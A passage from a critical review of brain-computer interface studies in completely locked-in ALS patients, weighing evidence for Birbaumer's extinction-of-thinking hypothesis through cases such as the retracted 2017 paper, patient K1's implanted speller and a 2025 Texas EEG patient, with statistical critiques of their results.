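A second report from 2017 used EEG rather than blood flow and came from outside Birbaumer's group. In *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017) tested 12 people with ALS in Palermo, three of whom they classed as being in CLIS. They strapped a small vibrator to each of the patient's wrists and a third to the back or shoulder as a distraction. The patient counted the buzzes on one wrist to answer yes and on the other to answer no, while an EEG cap recorded the P300, the brain's response to an awaited stimulus. One answer took 38 seconds.

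Of the three patients in CLIS, P1 answered nine out of ten known questions correctly and P4 answered seven. P7 did so badly in the preliminary test that the doctors asked P7 no questions. In a separate test of imagined hand movements, P1 scored 51 per cent and P4 scored 47 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper reports no such test for P7.

Spüler objected that ten questions are too few. Guessing gets at least nine right about one time in 93, and at least seven about one time in six. The researchers questioned nine patients this way, so he also corrected for nine chances of a lucky score. After that correction, no single patient's result was significant.

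Spüler's correction is right for the claim that P1 in particular could communicate, but it may understate the evidence. Together, P1 and P4 answered 16 of 20 questions correctly. Guessing would do that well only about one time in 170. If P7 had also answered ten questions and got five right, guessing would match the combined score one time in 47. Spüler thought the results deserved a larger test.

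The diagnosis is a bigger problem. Guger and colleagues list electrodes on the scalp but none beside the eyes, so they could not rule out the faint eye movements that let some apparently completely paralysed people spell. Five of the seven authors also worked for the company behind the system, one as its co-chief executive. If P1 was in CLIS, though, nine correct answers after less than 15 minutes of testing would count against the extinction hypothesis, because counting buzzes on one wrist and ignoring the rest takes effort.

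### What the retraction leaves

The retraction of the 2017 paper removes one reason to believe that people in CLIS can answer questions. The 2014 report on W.F. is now doubtful too, because the same group used the same approach with the same woman. Spüler concluded in 2019 that there was no sound scientific evidence of communication in CLIS. His conclusion was slightly too strong, because he did not discuss the woman who had answered her family by attending to a flickering lamp.

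These four patients, however, should not be counted with the seven who failed in Tübingen as evidence for extinction. The Tübingen patients had to learn a skill by trial and reward, which would be impossible for them under the hypothesis. The 2017 method relied on automatic answers, which could survive under the hypothesis. If people in CLIS gave no such answers, that would be more of a puzzle for Birbaumer's account than a confirmation of it.

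Even that conclusion would assume that the method works in people who are certainly thinking. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test it on healthy volunteers. They admit that they have no plausible physiological explanation for why thinking "yes" should raise blood oxygen and thinking "no" should lower it, and they cite a similar experiment in which EEG could not reliably separate the two answers in 14 healthy people. Naito's patients at least did something different for each answer. Someone who is thinking clearly may silently agree that Paris is in France and disagree that it is in Germany without producing any difference that a sensor on the forehead can detect.

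### The claim that the patients were happy

The 2017 paper also claimed that people in CLIS said they were happy, and many people remember this claim better than the method. Patients F, G and B supposedly gave repeated yes answers to statements about their quality of life. The team never put such statements to patient W because her scores were low and they thought she might be distressed.

If the program could not distinguish yes from no, these answers were not the patients'. One of the researchers' checks was also weak. It tested whether patients who agreed that they loved life also agreed that they were rarely sad. A contented person would answer yes to both, but a program that had drifted towards classifying every answer as yes would produce the same result.

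The claim still circulates online, often on pages that look new. ICT&health's *Completely Locked-in People able to Communicate via Brain-Computer Interface* describes infrared spectroscopy as "so far the only successful approach" for people in CLIS, and Neuroscience News' *Brain Computer Interface Allows Completely Locked In People to Communicate* reproduces the paper's summary. Copies of the paper also remain online without the retraction notice. A recent date may only mean that a website has updated its copyright line or reposted an old press release. Any statement that completely locked-in people report being happy is therefore worth checking to see whether it goes back to these three patients. The retraction does not affect the separate evidence from surveys of people who can still answer with their eyes.

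## The man who spelled with implanted electrodes

In 2019, about four months after anyone could last interpret his eye movements, a German man with ALS learned to spell sentences by raising and lowering a tone that followed the firing of cells in his brain. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), with Birbaumer as senior author, describes the case. The case is better evidence than any of the cases so far that a person in CLIS can want particular things and work to get them, but we can learn much less from it about whether goals fade after several years without results.

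### Four ways of answering

Live Science's *Brain-computer interface helps patient with locked-in syndrome communicate* calls the man patient K1. He was born in 1985, and doctors diagnosed his ALS in August 2015. By the end of that year he could not speak or walk. From July 2016 he lived at home on a ventilator and a feeding tube. Silvoni and colleagues compare the four ways he communicated over the next four years.

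| Period | What he did | How he chose letters | Delay before he noticed an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to August 2017 | Looked at a target | Eye tracker and screen | Less than 0.07 seconds |
| August 2017 to early 2018 | Moved his eyes for yes | Relatives with a transparent letter board | Up to 10 seconds |
| Early 2018 to February 2019 | Moved his eyes for yes | Electrodes beside the eyes, letters read aloud | 3 to 10 seconds |
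| June 2019 to June 2020 | Changed the firing of brain cells | Implanted electrodes, letters read aloud | 0.25 seconds |

K1 expected to lose his eye movements and asked for another way to communicate, so his family contacted Birbaumer and Chaudhary. He became one of the four people who spelled with faint eye movements in the study by Tonin and colleagues. He copied words correctly in 7 of 14 sessions and wrote a meaningful sentence of his own in 5 of 9. He last spelled successfully in February 2019, when the signal from his eyes had dropped below 20 microvolts.

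By then he had agreed to brain surgery, confirming it with his eyes. His wife and sister, who were legally responsible for him, gave written permission, and a family judge visited him before approving the operation.

### Eighty-five days without a usable signal

In March 2019, surgeons placed one array of 64 electrodes in the part of K1's motor cortex that controls the hand. They placed a second array two centimetres away in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. The next day, the team began asking him questions with known answers and told him to reply with his eyes, as before. They also asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hands, tongue and feet. None of this changed the firing of his brain cells in a way the computer could use.

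The electrodes were working. When somebody moved K1's fingers or wrist for him, cells under both arrays responded consistently. The man with the electrode grid had shown the same contrast, with a clear response to passive movement and none to imagined movement.

Birbaumer recalls growing hopeless and wondering whether his prediction about the extinction of thinking had come true. Until day 86, a program had searched for patterns in K1's brain activity. The team then began playing the activity of his neurons to him as a tone, and he had to work out for himself how to change it. He shifted the pitch on his first attempt, first matched a target pitch on day 98, and was spelling by day 106.

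In his 2024 review, Birbaumer dates the breakthrough to day 87 and says K1 spelled his first sentence the same day. The 2022 paper spreads these events over three weeks. Three weeks of practice suggests that K1 learned something, whereas immediate success might mean only that the team had found a better way to read a signal he was already producing.

It is not clear what he was doing in his head. Birbaumer says he told K1 to try "thinking", because imagining things had not worked. The Wyss Center's *Completely locked-in man uses brain-computer interface to communicate*, a statement from the Geneva institute that helped run the study, says he attempted different movements. But when the team asked K1, he answered "Eye movement", according to the New York Times' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* (2022). Imagined eye movements had failed in the first weeks. If K1's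 answer is right, the tone helped him find a version of this old habit that affected the right cells.

If the team had given up on day 85, K1 would have looked like another person in CLIS who could not use a BCI, and perhaps like further evidence of extinction. Nearly three months of failure with good electrodes turned out to be very weak evidence about whether he had goals. His case is a reason to think that people in CLIS who are thinking clearly fail more often than previously estimated, and so to give the seven Tübingen failures less weight.

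### From firing cells to letters

Whenever a nearby cell fires, an electrode picks up a brief spike in voltage. The software counted these spikes over the previous second and updated the count four times a second. Let r be the firing rate at one electrode, and let a and b be the bottom and top of its working range, which the team set each day. The software converted the rate into a number x between 0 and 1, and then into a pitch in hertz:

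x = (r − a) / (b − a)

pitch = 120 + 360x

Suppose the range is 5 to 25 spikes a second. If the cell fires 20 times a second, x is 0.75 and K1 hears a tone of 390 hertz, roughly the G above middle C. In an example the team published, x had to stay above 0.7 (372 hertz) for a yes and below 0.3 (228 hertz) for a no, and anything in between counted as no answer. In the speller, he typically had to hold the pitch in the yes or no range for half a second.

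The software could average the signals from several electrodes, but the team used a single electrode in 268 blocks of spelling and more than one in only 64, according to the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them. Nearly all the useful signals came from a few electrodes in the supplementary motor area.

Each day began with ten minutes of rest, followed by practice. The computer played a high or a low tone, and K1 tried to bring his own tone to the same pitch. A block usually had ten high and ten low targets in mixed order. In some blocks a short extra sound rewarded him for holding the right pitch. If he got about 80 per cent right, the team usually moved on to spelling, which worked like this:

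1. A synthetic voice names a group of letters by its colour. "Yellow", for example, stands for E, A, D, C, B and F.
2. K1 raises the tone to accept the group or lowers it to hear the next colour. If he accepts, he has to confirm his choice.
3. The voice reads out the letters in that group one at a time, and he rejects each one until it reaches the letter he wants.
4. He accepts that letter and confirms it.

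Choosing a B therefore takes eight answers: two yeses for yellow, four noes for E, A, D and C, and two yeses for B. K1 got 86.6 per cent of trials right in practice blocks just before spelling. At that rate, he would give eight correct answers in a row only about one time in three. Many mistakes would only slow him down, because he could reject a wrong choice when asked to confirm it. But some would get through, which helps to explain why his messages contain stray letters.

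### What he wrote

The 2022 paper covers 135 days of sessions between day 106 and day 462 after the operation. On 28 of those days, K1 controlled the tone too poorly for the team to try the speller. They tried it on the other 107 days, and he produced intelligible messages on 44 of them. These messages totaled 5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes, or about one character a minute, and he did not get faster over the year.

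K1 began by copying his own name, his son's and his wife's. On day 107 he thanked Birbaumer and the team. Many of his later messages were instructions to his carers, such as "everybody must use gel on my eye more often", which he spelled on day 254. Others were about the software. On day 183 he told the researchers to "turn on word recognition", and on day 461 he asked why they couldn't leave the system on. He wrote these in English, apparently because two of the researchers were not native German speakers. On five different days he asked the team to come back that evening and continue.

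On day 462 he asked for a new bed and asked to come along to a barbecue the next day. He also listed the meals he wanted through his feeding tube, starting with curry and potatoes. The list is 125 characters long in German and would have taken almost two hours at his average speed. Each character took at least four answers, so he had to give at least 500. This is a very clear example of goal-directed thinking, because he had to remember what he wanted and how far he had got, and keep believing that someone would eventually make the meals.

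### Choosing the intelligible days

Earlier findings of misconduct against Chaudhary and Birbaumer shaped how people received the paper. Brendan Allison of the University of California San Diego told the New York Times to take the work "with a massive mountain of salt". Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting of the University of Freiburg called it solid. Neither was a complete outsider, since Allison's team had reported yes-or-no answers from people in CLIS in 2017 and Mrachacz-Kersting had written a review with Chaudhary and Birbaumer in 2021.

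The team took precautions that address several of the earlier faults. The software automatically logged every session, including its settings and program version, though the researchers admit they lost the data from one practice session and one spelling session. They published the firing rates, event logs and code, so other scientists can check whether the recorded firing rates produce the letters the paper reports. Those scientists would have to request the raw recordings, which the team does not release openly for privacy reasons.

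The ratings of K1's messages are a weaker point. Three of the authors, including Chaudhary, decided which messages were intelligible. A message with mistakes or unfinished words could still count if the family or an experimenter worked out a meaning that they agreed on. On day 161, for example, K1 spelled "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which they read as an instruction to keep his head straight. One referee asked for examples of what K1 had spelled on the unsuccessful days. The authors added more sentences, but all of them make sense, so readers still cannot see what he spelled on the 63 days when his output was unintelligible.

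Picking the best days from a long series can make noise look like a short word, but not like a long message. If the computer were turning random firing into yeses and noes, it would tend to choose letters from the beginning of the list. Someone searching through enough of these might find "da" or "ab", which are both German words, but would not find a request for goulash soup followed by pea soup. A person holding a letter board can steer a message without meaning to, but here a program chose each letter from the firing rate. K1's longer messages are therefore convincing even though the raters knew him and wanted him to succeed.

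The figure of 86.6 per cent (4,936 correct trials out of 5,700) also comes from selected data. It covers only the practice blocks just before spelling, and the team usually went on to spelling only when a block had gone well. Leaving out the bad days guaranteed a respectable average in the retracted 2017 paper, but here K1 had too many good blocks for luck to explain. Someone guessing would get at least 16 of 20 trials right about once in 169 blocks. Over all 1,176 practice blocks, guessing would have produced about seven such results, and K1 had more than 230.

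A referee pointed out that the target tones in the practice trials might have changed the firing of K1's cells by themselves, with a high tone speeding them up and a low tone slowing them down. The team never played the tones without asking him to respond, because they worried that changing the procedure might disrupt or extinguish the only skill he had. So high practice scores don't prove that he was controlling the tone on purpose. The spelling is better evidence, because the computer played no target tone during it and only K1 knew which letter he wanted.

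The referees also asked how many of the letters were wrong. The researchers answered that they could not say for free spelling, because nobody knew what K1 had meant to write, and that they had run few copying sessions because their aim was to let him communicate. They later reported an information rate of about 5 bits a minute. With 30 options, one correct character carries 4.9 bits, so this is close to the rate he would have reached at his spelling speed if nearly every letter had been the one he intended. His messages contain stray letters, so the true rate was probably lower.

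### Was he completely locked in?

K1's eyes may not have been completely still. The team later analysed the recordings from around his eyes and found differences between yes and no even after he could no longer use his eyes to spell. One referee found it "unsettling" that the diagnosis of CLIS seemed to depend on the limits of the available equipment. The team replied that the differences appeared only over tens of trials and varied from session to session, so they were useless for communication. They added to the paper that a more sensitive measurement might show that the diagnosis was wrong.

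The woman who answered with a flickering lamp is a better-documented case of complete paralysis, because her eye recordings did not change with the task. Whether K1's eyes could still twitch matters less for the extinction hypothesis than for his diagnosis. An eye movement that nobody could detect would have brought him no results, so from February to June 2019 he was in the situation the hypothesis describes either way. A twitch would matter more for Washburn's motor theory, in which tiny movements can keep thought going by themselves.

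### Dementia and poor control

Journal-club slides from May 2022 suggest that K1 probably had frontotemporal dementia as well as ALS, but offer no evidence. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that 5 to 15 per cent of people with ALS have full frontotemporal dementia, so that alone makes the diagnosis unlikely. A scan before his surgery showed no brain shrinkage, which makes it less likely still, although a scan can look normal early in the disease.

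K1's messages are stronger evidence than the scan. He remembered which colour stood for which letters, switched languages to suit his readers and made plans for the next day. Silvoni and colleagues infer from the messages that his hippocampus, his language areas and several other regions were working well, but this is speculative, since nobody recorded from those regions. No one reported giving him a formal test of memory or attention either, so he may have had milder problems. Lapses of attention could explain some of the days when he wrote nothing intelligible.

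One referee thought the results might show the opposite of what the authors claimed. In BrainGate, an American research programme, paralysed people with similar implants have typed far faster, and one man with a spinal cord injury wrote at close to ordinary handwriting speed by imagining the pen strokes. The authors agreed that their system was not very reliable, but pointed out that everyone in BrainGate could still move or communicate in some way.

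They suggest several explanations for K1's poor control, including damage to the cells, the lack of sensation from moving muscles, a short attention span and changes in motivation. A change in motivation would be close to what Birbaumer means by extinction. But if K1's goals had partly faded and then returned once the speller began to produce results, he should have improved over the following year. His speed stayed the same, which fits a lasting limit in his brain or the equipment better than a slow recovery of motivation. The equipment could also have hidden such a recovery, because he had to wait for a voice to read out the letters however eager he was.

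### Does K1 refute the hypothesis?

Silvoni and colleagues would accept a single case as disproof if the person learned to use an unfamiliar BCI by trial and reward after entering CLIS. K1 seems to be such a case. He entered CLIS in February 2019 and learned to control the tone in June. Silvoni and colleagues themselves argue that this was a new skill. He had previously used his eyes to answer a question and waited several seconds to hear the result, whereas the implant required him to match a pitch, which he could hear change within a quarter of a second. Only the arrangement of the letters was the same, and knowing that arrangement does not teach anyone to control a brain cell.

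A defender of the hypothesis can dispute this by arguing that K1 carried an old skill into CLIS, which the hypothesis allows. Live Science reports the researchers' caveat that he had trained before he lost all movement, and that it is unclear whether someone already in CLIS could start from nothing. If he did control the tone by imagining eye movements, he was using the same mental effort that had meant yes since 2017. But the old skill had not worked for 85 days. He still had to learn how to make it affect the tone, and he did so through feedback and reward while completely paralysed.

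The stronger defence is that he had been in CLIS for only about four months. This has some merit, because Birbaumer had always described extinction as gradual. But Silvoni and colleagues set no minimum period in their test. If four months is too short, the test needs a different rule, and they do not say what it should be.

K1's months of failure resembled an extinction experiment, because the team kept asking him to imagine movements and nothing he did had any effect. In the earlier example, the man calling for help almost gave up after 22 fruitless attempts. K1 must have made far more, yet he was still willing to try on day 86. Either his expectations fell much more slowly than in the example, or they had fallen and recovered as soon as he heard the tone change. The researchers' encouragement may also have kept him going, although he received it whether or not he succeeded.

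Most of his messages, however, cannot be used against the hypothesis. By the time he asked for curry or a barbecue, his thoughts had been bringing results for most of a year, and the hypothesis predicts that goals survive then. Silvoni and colleagues emphasise that he could reason well after more than a year of being completely locked in, but the hypothesis concerns how long he had gone without results, and only the weeks around day 106 test that. In the few published messages from those weeks, he copied three names, thanked the team and, on day 108, spelled a phrase about a bedsore, telling a carer to move his arms. This is modest evidence that he still cared about other people and still wanted things done for him.

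K1's case therefore refutes any version of the hypothesis in which goals disappear within weeks or a few months of complete paralysis. It also counts against the strict motor theory of thought, since he learned something new and planned for the next day without any useful movement. It does not show what would have happened if his family had found Birbaumer five years later.

### The revised hypothesis

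Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating. They offer several reasons why K1 might have succeeded where others failed:

- He had been completely paralysed for only a short time.
- He already knew the speller.
- His brain showed no visible damage on the scan.
- The implanted electrodes gave a much clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp.
- He probably had good support from his family, his carers and the researchers.

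They then propose that a person's social situation may contribute to extinction, along with the length of paralysis and the lack of rewards. They also suggest replacing "ideomotor" with "ideosensorimotor", because K1 formed a new link between an intention and a sound without moving.

The second change is reasonable. The ideomotor loop requires an attempt to have an effect that the person can perceive, and a change in pitch can do this as well as the feeling of a moving arm. But the revision also removes much of what made CLIS special in the original theory. If sounds are enough, the problem is that nobody has given the person a way to produce an effect, rather than complete paralysis itself.

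The social element is harder to assess because Silvoni and colleagues never define it, saying that it is outside the scope of their paper. They also have no direct measure of the support that K1 received, and infer it partly from how well things went. If defenders can explain any success or failure by the quality of the patient's support, no patient could count against the hypothesis.

### Birbaumer's two statements

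In his 2024 review, Birbaumer makes two statements about the extinction of thinking that seem to conflict. After telling K1's story, he writes that it "does not take place" and that successful communication keeps thinking going. Several pages later, he writes that people with ALS who spend several years completely paralysed and without communication may be assumed to undergo a "partial extinction" of thinking and imagination.

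The two statements are compatible if the first applies only to people who can communicate. But then the first statement doesn't reject the hypothesis, which always implied that thoughts persist when they bring results. On this reading, Birbaumer has kept the central idea but now holds that extinction takes several years and may be incomplete.

Birbaumer's evidence for the slower version is that people who had answered yes-or-no questions through a BCI for years never progressed to choosing letters. K1, who had been completely paralysed for only a short time, was the only patient who did. But K1 was also the only one with electrodes inside his brain. The others used electrodes on the scalp or sensors that measured blood flow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of years in CLIS from the effect of a worse signal. An independent analysis had also found no sign that the best-known of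 these other patients were answering at all. Birbaumer still counts four of them as having learned to say yes and no, and he does not mention in the review that the journal had retracted the report on them.

K1's later decline does not settle the matter either. By 2022, his answers had become slower and less reliable, and the team often could not make them out. The neuroscientist Jonas Zimmermann, who was looking after the implant, thought the ageing electrodes were the most likely cause. ALS could also have damaged the cells, as it probably did in the woman from Utrecht. Extinction is a poor explanation, because the decline began while he still had a way to communicate. Once a failing system stops responding to someone's efforts, though, extinction could make the decline worse.

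### Can anyone still test it?

The revised hypothesis still predicts that people who have gone longer without any communication will find it harder to learn a new way of communicating, even with the same equipment and similar brain damage. To test this, researchers would have to decide in advance how many years count as long, what they mean by good support and which result would show a partial loss of goals. Silvoni and colleagues do none of this, so their version of the hypothesis is too vague to be refuted.

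K1 matched the target pitch 12 days after he first heard the tone and was spelling 20 days after, which gives a rough standard for comparison. If surgeons gave the same implant to someone who had spent five years in CLIS unable to answer anyone, and that person learned to spell in three or four weeks, Birbaumer's revised version would be very hard to defend. He could say that five years was still not long enough, but each success after a longer silence would make that less believable. He could also say that extinction had been only partial, but then he would have to explain what had been lost, since the person could evidently still want something, learn how to ask for it and keep at it for hours.

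A failure would be much less informative. Five more years of ALS might have destroyed the cells the person needed, or the team might have given up one day too early, as they nearly did with K1. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by checking whether the cells still responded when somebody moved the person's hand, and by repeating the brain scan, but they could not remove it with one patient. Comparing learning times in a dozen people with the same implant would be far better, but so few people with CLIS agree to brain surgery that this may never happen.

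No ethics committee would allow researchers to leave someone without communication for years to test a theory, so they will have to rely on people they first meet after a long silence. *Electroencephalography-based endogenous brain–computer interface for online communication* describes one, a 62-year-old woman with ALS who had lost all voluntary movement, including blinking, by early 2015, before the researchers began working with her. Her doctors took her tears at the news of a relative's death as a further sign that she was conscious. Someone like her is a better candidate than K1 because she had no chance to practise with the BCI before her paralysis was complete. But she would meet the test only if she had to learn something by trial and reward. If the computer recognised a mental task she could already do, her success would show that she could still think on purpose. That would itself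 be evidence against extinction, but it would not show that she could learn a new way to act.

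## The Texas patient who answered through scalp electrodes

In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin trained a 58-year-old man with ALS to answer yes-or-no questions by changing two of his brain rhythms, recorded from his scalp. *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2025) reports that he told his caregiver what he needed and answered some general-knowledge questions. If this is right, he learned without surgery to do something K1 had needed implanted electrodes for. But it is not certain that the answers were his, or that he was in CLIS.

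Doctors diagnosed his ALS in November 2017, and within a year he could not speak or walk. He used an eye tracker until October 2020, when his eye movements began to fail. Switches and muscle sensors did not work, so he answered with his eyebrows, eyes or cheeks while somebody held up a letter board. This worked for a few years, then became increasingly erratic. By March 2024, when the BCI sessions began, he had no reliable movement left. He died that September. Liu and colleagues mention no earlier BCI training. They do not say when he gave his last clear answer, so he may have been silent for a few weeks or for many months before the sessions.

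### "Make it noisy"

The man had seven sessions of about 45 minutes over roughly eight weeks, three for training and four for answering questions. In training, a voice told him either "Make it noisy" or "Make it clean", and a screen showed him his own EEG. For "noisy" he had to find a mental state that made the waves bigger, without being told what to imagine, and for "clean" he had to let them flatten. The screen showed only activity between 7 and 30 cycles per second, which covers the alpha rhythm (up to 12) and the beta rhythm (above 12).

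A tone also played for ten seconds in each training trial, high-pitched for noisy and low-pitched for clean. It grew louder whatever he did, to prepare him for the real feedback later. Only the display on the screen depended on his brain activity, but he could not keep his eyes open for long or hold his gaze steady.

A program then looked for the measurements that best separated noisy from clean trials. It started with 64 measurements, the strength of each of the two rhythms at 32 electrodes, and kept at most 20. The answering sessions used no screen. He heard a question and then a bell, and made his EEG noisy for yes or clean for no. The tone now depended on his EEG. Its pitch indicated which answer the program rated more likely, and its volume indicated the level of certainty.

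The program did not let a single burst of activity decide the answer. It kept a running estimate P of the probability of each answer, and updated it with every new reading p:

P ← 0.95P + 0.05p

If P starts at 0.5 and every reading gives yes a probability of 0.9, P passes 0.6 on the sixth reading. Once the estimate crossed a threshold, the computer announced "You selected Yes" or "You selected No". If neither answer reached its threshold within 20 seconds, the trial ended without an answer.

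### General knowledge

The general-knowledge questions were easy ones, such as whether human hearts beat and whether a year has 1,000 days. Liu and colleagues report that the man answered at chance level in the first and last sessions and above chance in the two between.

"Above chance" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the accuracy a for the accuracy e that guessing would give:

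kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 0 means the answers were no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means they were all correct. In the two better sessions it was above 0.20, which means more than 60 per cent correct if yes and no are equally common. To find the chance level, the team shuffled the correct answers 10,000 times and took the average kappa. Guessing exceeds its own average about half the time, so a man who was not answering at all would be expected to exceed the chance level in about two sessions out of four. The usual comparison is with a score that guessing would reach only one time in 20.

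Because the team had sometimes set the thresholds too high during the sessions, they also worked out afterwards how often the estimate would have reached 60 per cent for the correct answer. On this measure he scored 57 per cent in the first session and at least 60 per cent in each of the others. But no session had more than 20 of these questions, and guessing gets 12 or more out of 20 right about one time in four. In three of the four sessions, one answer was also correct 60 per cent of the time, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 60 per cent. Kappa corrects for this and the second measure does not, which may be why the last session looks passable on the second measure but like guesswork on kappa.

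Some of the imbalance arose because the researchers cut runs short when he yawned or seemed to lose interest. A drowsy man can score at chance in one session and answer properly in the next, and these results are too few and too close to chance to show whether he had control.

### His own needs

The answers about his needs look far better. The caregiver supplied 13 questions over three sessions, and by the 60 per cent measure he got four out of five right in the first session and four out of four in each of the other two. Someone guessing would get at least 12 of the 13 right only about one time in 585. The perfect final session is less remarkable by itself, since someone guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

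These odds assume that the right answers were known, but they weren't. After each answer, the caregiver rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and the team counted answers rated 4 or 5 as correct. The caregiver knew the man well and could consider the time of day and how he looked. But a caregiver told that he is uncomfortable may find that believable, and might have found the opposite believable too.

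The table gives the odds of the same scores if the computer had picked its answers at random, depending on how many random answers the caregiver would have accepted.

| Random answers the caregiver would accept | At least 12 out of 13 "correct" | Four out of four "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 in 585 | 1 in 16 |
| 80 per cent | About 1 in 4 | About 2 in 5 |
| 90 per cent | About 3 in 5 | About 2 in 3 |

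Nobody measured the real figure. It would be 50 per cent if the caregiver always knew the truth, and higher if the caregiver was often unsure and inclined to trust the machine.

In the last session, the man's answers added up to a message that he was uncomfortable, had pain in his back and wanted his lower back massaged. This is weaker evidence of goal-directed thought than K1's message about curry and potatoes. Each question followed from the previous answer, so any series of answers would have produced a sensible message, while random choices in K1's speller would have produced gibberish. K1 also had to bring up the subject himself, whereas here the caregiver had thought of the back pain and the massage.

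A better check would have taken very little effort. The caregiver could have written down the expected answer before the computer announced its own, or asked each question again in the opposite form on another day, as Birbaumer's group did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that he did better on these questions because they mattered to him. That would fit the extinction hypothesis well, since an answer about back pain can bring a massage, unlike an answer about the length of a year. But the researchers scored the two kinds of question so differently that the scoring alone may explain the gap.

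### Brain or muscle?

The recordings offer some evidence that does not depend on the caregiver. Beta activity was stronger in noisy trials than in clean ones, and the difference was significant at three electrodes near the top of the head, both in training and when he answered questions.

The statistics overstate this result. The program took a reading every second from the previous two seconds of EEG, so a ten-second trial yielded about nine overlapping readings. Liu and colleagues shuffled these readings as though each were independent. Chaudhary and colleagues had made a similar mistake by treating neighbouring channels as separate evidence. The right test would shuffle whole trials, and some of the differences might then no longer be significant. In training, the two kinds of trial also sounded different, so the patient's brain may have been reacting partly to the words and the pitch.

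Even a real difference could have come from his muscles. Tensing the forehead, jaw or neck makes an EEG noisier, especially in the beta range, and he was looking for anything that would make the trace noisier. The researchers don't report recording muscle activity separately or removing it from the EEG. Their filter would have removed most of the slow signals from eye movements, but not the signals from muscle tension. His yawns show that some muscles in his face or jaw still worked, although a person can yawn without being able to move those muscles on purpose.

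The position of the three electrodes suggests that muscle activity wasn't the whole explanation, because there is little muscle at the top of the head and interference is usually worst around the edges. But one electrode near the right temple also showed a significant difference while he was answering, so muscle may have contributed. The team could investigate this without another patient, because muscle activity extends well above 30 cycles per second and their equipment sampled fast enough to capture it.

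If the patient was tensing a muscle too weakly for anyone to see, he was not strictly in CLIS. Liu and colleagues state that no clinician had diagnosed him with it. As with K1's eyes, though, a hidden twitch would matter more for the diagnosis than for whether goals survive.

### Does he pass the test?

Silvoni and colleagues' test requires a patient who learns to use an unfamiliar BCI after entering CLIS. The BCI seems to have been new to the Texas patient, but it is uncertain whether he was in CLIS, and the evidence that he learned anything is weak.

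His results did not clearly improve from session to session. Liu and colleagues point out that alpha activity changed over a wider area once he had real feedback, and suggest that he had learned a strategy. None of those changes was significant after they corrected for the number of electrodes. His learning is also hard to separate from the program's, because the program was fitted to his training data and might have picked up a mental habit he already had.

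He is therefore a possible counterexample, but a much weaker one than K1. If the answers about his back were his, he still wanted relief and would work to get it after losing all reliable movement. Even then, his case would provide little evidence about the slower version of the hypothesis, because nobody knows how long he had been silent.

### Two studies from 2026

Two larger or more sophisticated studies from 2026 found signs of intention in people who could hardly move, but neither shows whether a person in CLIS can still form an intention.

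du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, tested 42 patients with brain injuries in hospitals, care homes and private homes in Britain and Ireland. Thirty-one had a diagnosis of impaired consciousness, ten were in LIS and one was in CLIS. Patients imagined two different movements, such as lifting a weight with the left arm or the right, while a program tried to tell from their EEG which one they were imagining. Those who did well enough moved on to training with sound and then to yes-or-no questions in a familiar voice.

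Thirty-one of the 42 passed the first stage, including eight of the 14 whom doctors had classed as awake but unaware. In the combined LIS and CLIS group, ten of 11 passed, and all ten reached the questions. The paper does not report whether the person in CLIS was the one who failed or one of the ten who passed, who were among the best in the study.

In their supporting information, du Bois and colleagues report accuracies of 84 to 86 per cent for this group on the four types of question. Accuracy was already 54 to 62 per cent in the second before the patients were supposed to respond, probably because the analysis picked the best moment in each period. It searched one second before the cue and more than six seconds after it, so chance could inflate the later scores more. The gap is still large enough that many of these patients were probably following instructions. But the team calculated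 the accuracies after the sessions, from many repetitions of the same questions, so the figures do not show that a family could rely on a single answer.

The person in CLIS could be unusually informative, because the study excluded people with progressive neurological diseases such as ALS. Other scientists can get the recordings on request. This person's individual result, with the date of their last voluntary movement and a scan of their cortex, would be more useful than the group average for testing whether goal-directed thought dies out.

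The other study, *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2026), used implants. Jude, Haro and colleagues recorded from the brain of one person with advanced ALS who was in LIS, not CLIS. The participant was on a ventilator and had long been unable to speak. A computer identified the speech sounds and words the person was trying to say far more often than chance, but it was less accurate with whole sentences than similar systems are for people who still have some speech.

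Even so, the result bears on how extinction works. This person's attempts to speak had long ago stopped producing speech, while other ways of communicating presumably still worked. This is roughly the comparison between a rewarded and an unrewarded skill that would test the hypothesis in ALS, except that nobody measured the speech signal before the person lost their voice. The unrewarded skill, attempted speech, had not disappeared, though it may have weakened, since whole sentences were harder to decode. The disease or the position of the electrodes could also explain that difficulty.

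The most impressive recent implant results come from people whose condition is even further from CLIS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS and severely slurred speech who communicated almost two million words at home over nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute.

### Other recent attempts

Among patients described as completely locked in, the Texas man appears to be the only new one whose answers researchers reported individually in 2025 or 2026. *EEG-Based Framework for Reflexive and Perceptual Assessment in CLIS* (2025) mentions an earlier ten-month study of one person in CLIS whose EEG varied widely and whose BCI results were unpredictable. The researchers suspected that changes in attention and alertness were the cause. They now propose checking what a patient can perceive before trying to communicate, but have tested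 the procedure only on healthy volunteers.

*Eye-Tracking and BCI Integration for Assistive Communication in Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) still cites the extinction hypothesis as a possible reason for poor results in CLIS. It proposes combining an eye tracker with a BCI, so that people can start using the BCI before their eyes fail and never go through a long period without communication. That study also tested only healthy people. If the approach works in ALS, it would benefit patients whether or not the hypothesis is true, but the hypothesis would become harder to test because fewer people would go through such a period.

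## What paralysed people have reported about their own thinking

Nobody with ALS has recovered from years of CLIS and described what they thought about. The people who can describe paralysis were in situations only partly like CLIS. Some could signal with their eyes throughout, others were conscious for years while doctors believed they were not, and a few lost all movement to a drug or an illness but regained it within hours or months.

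### People who could still signal

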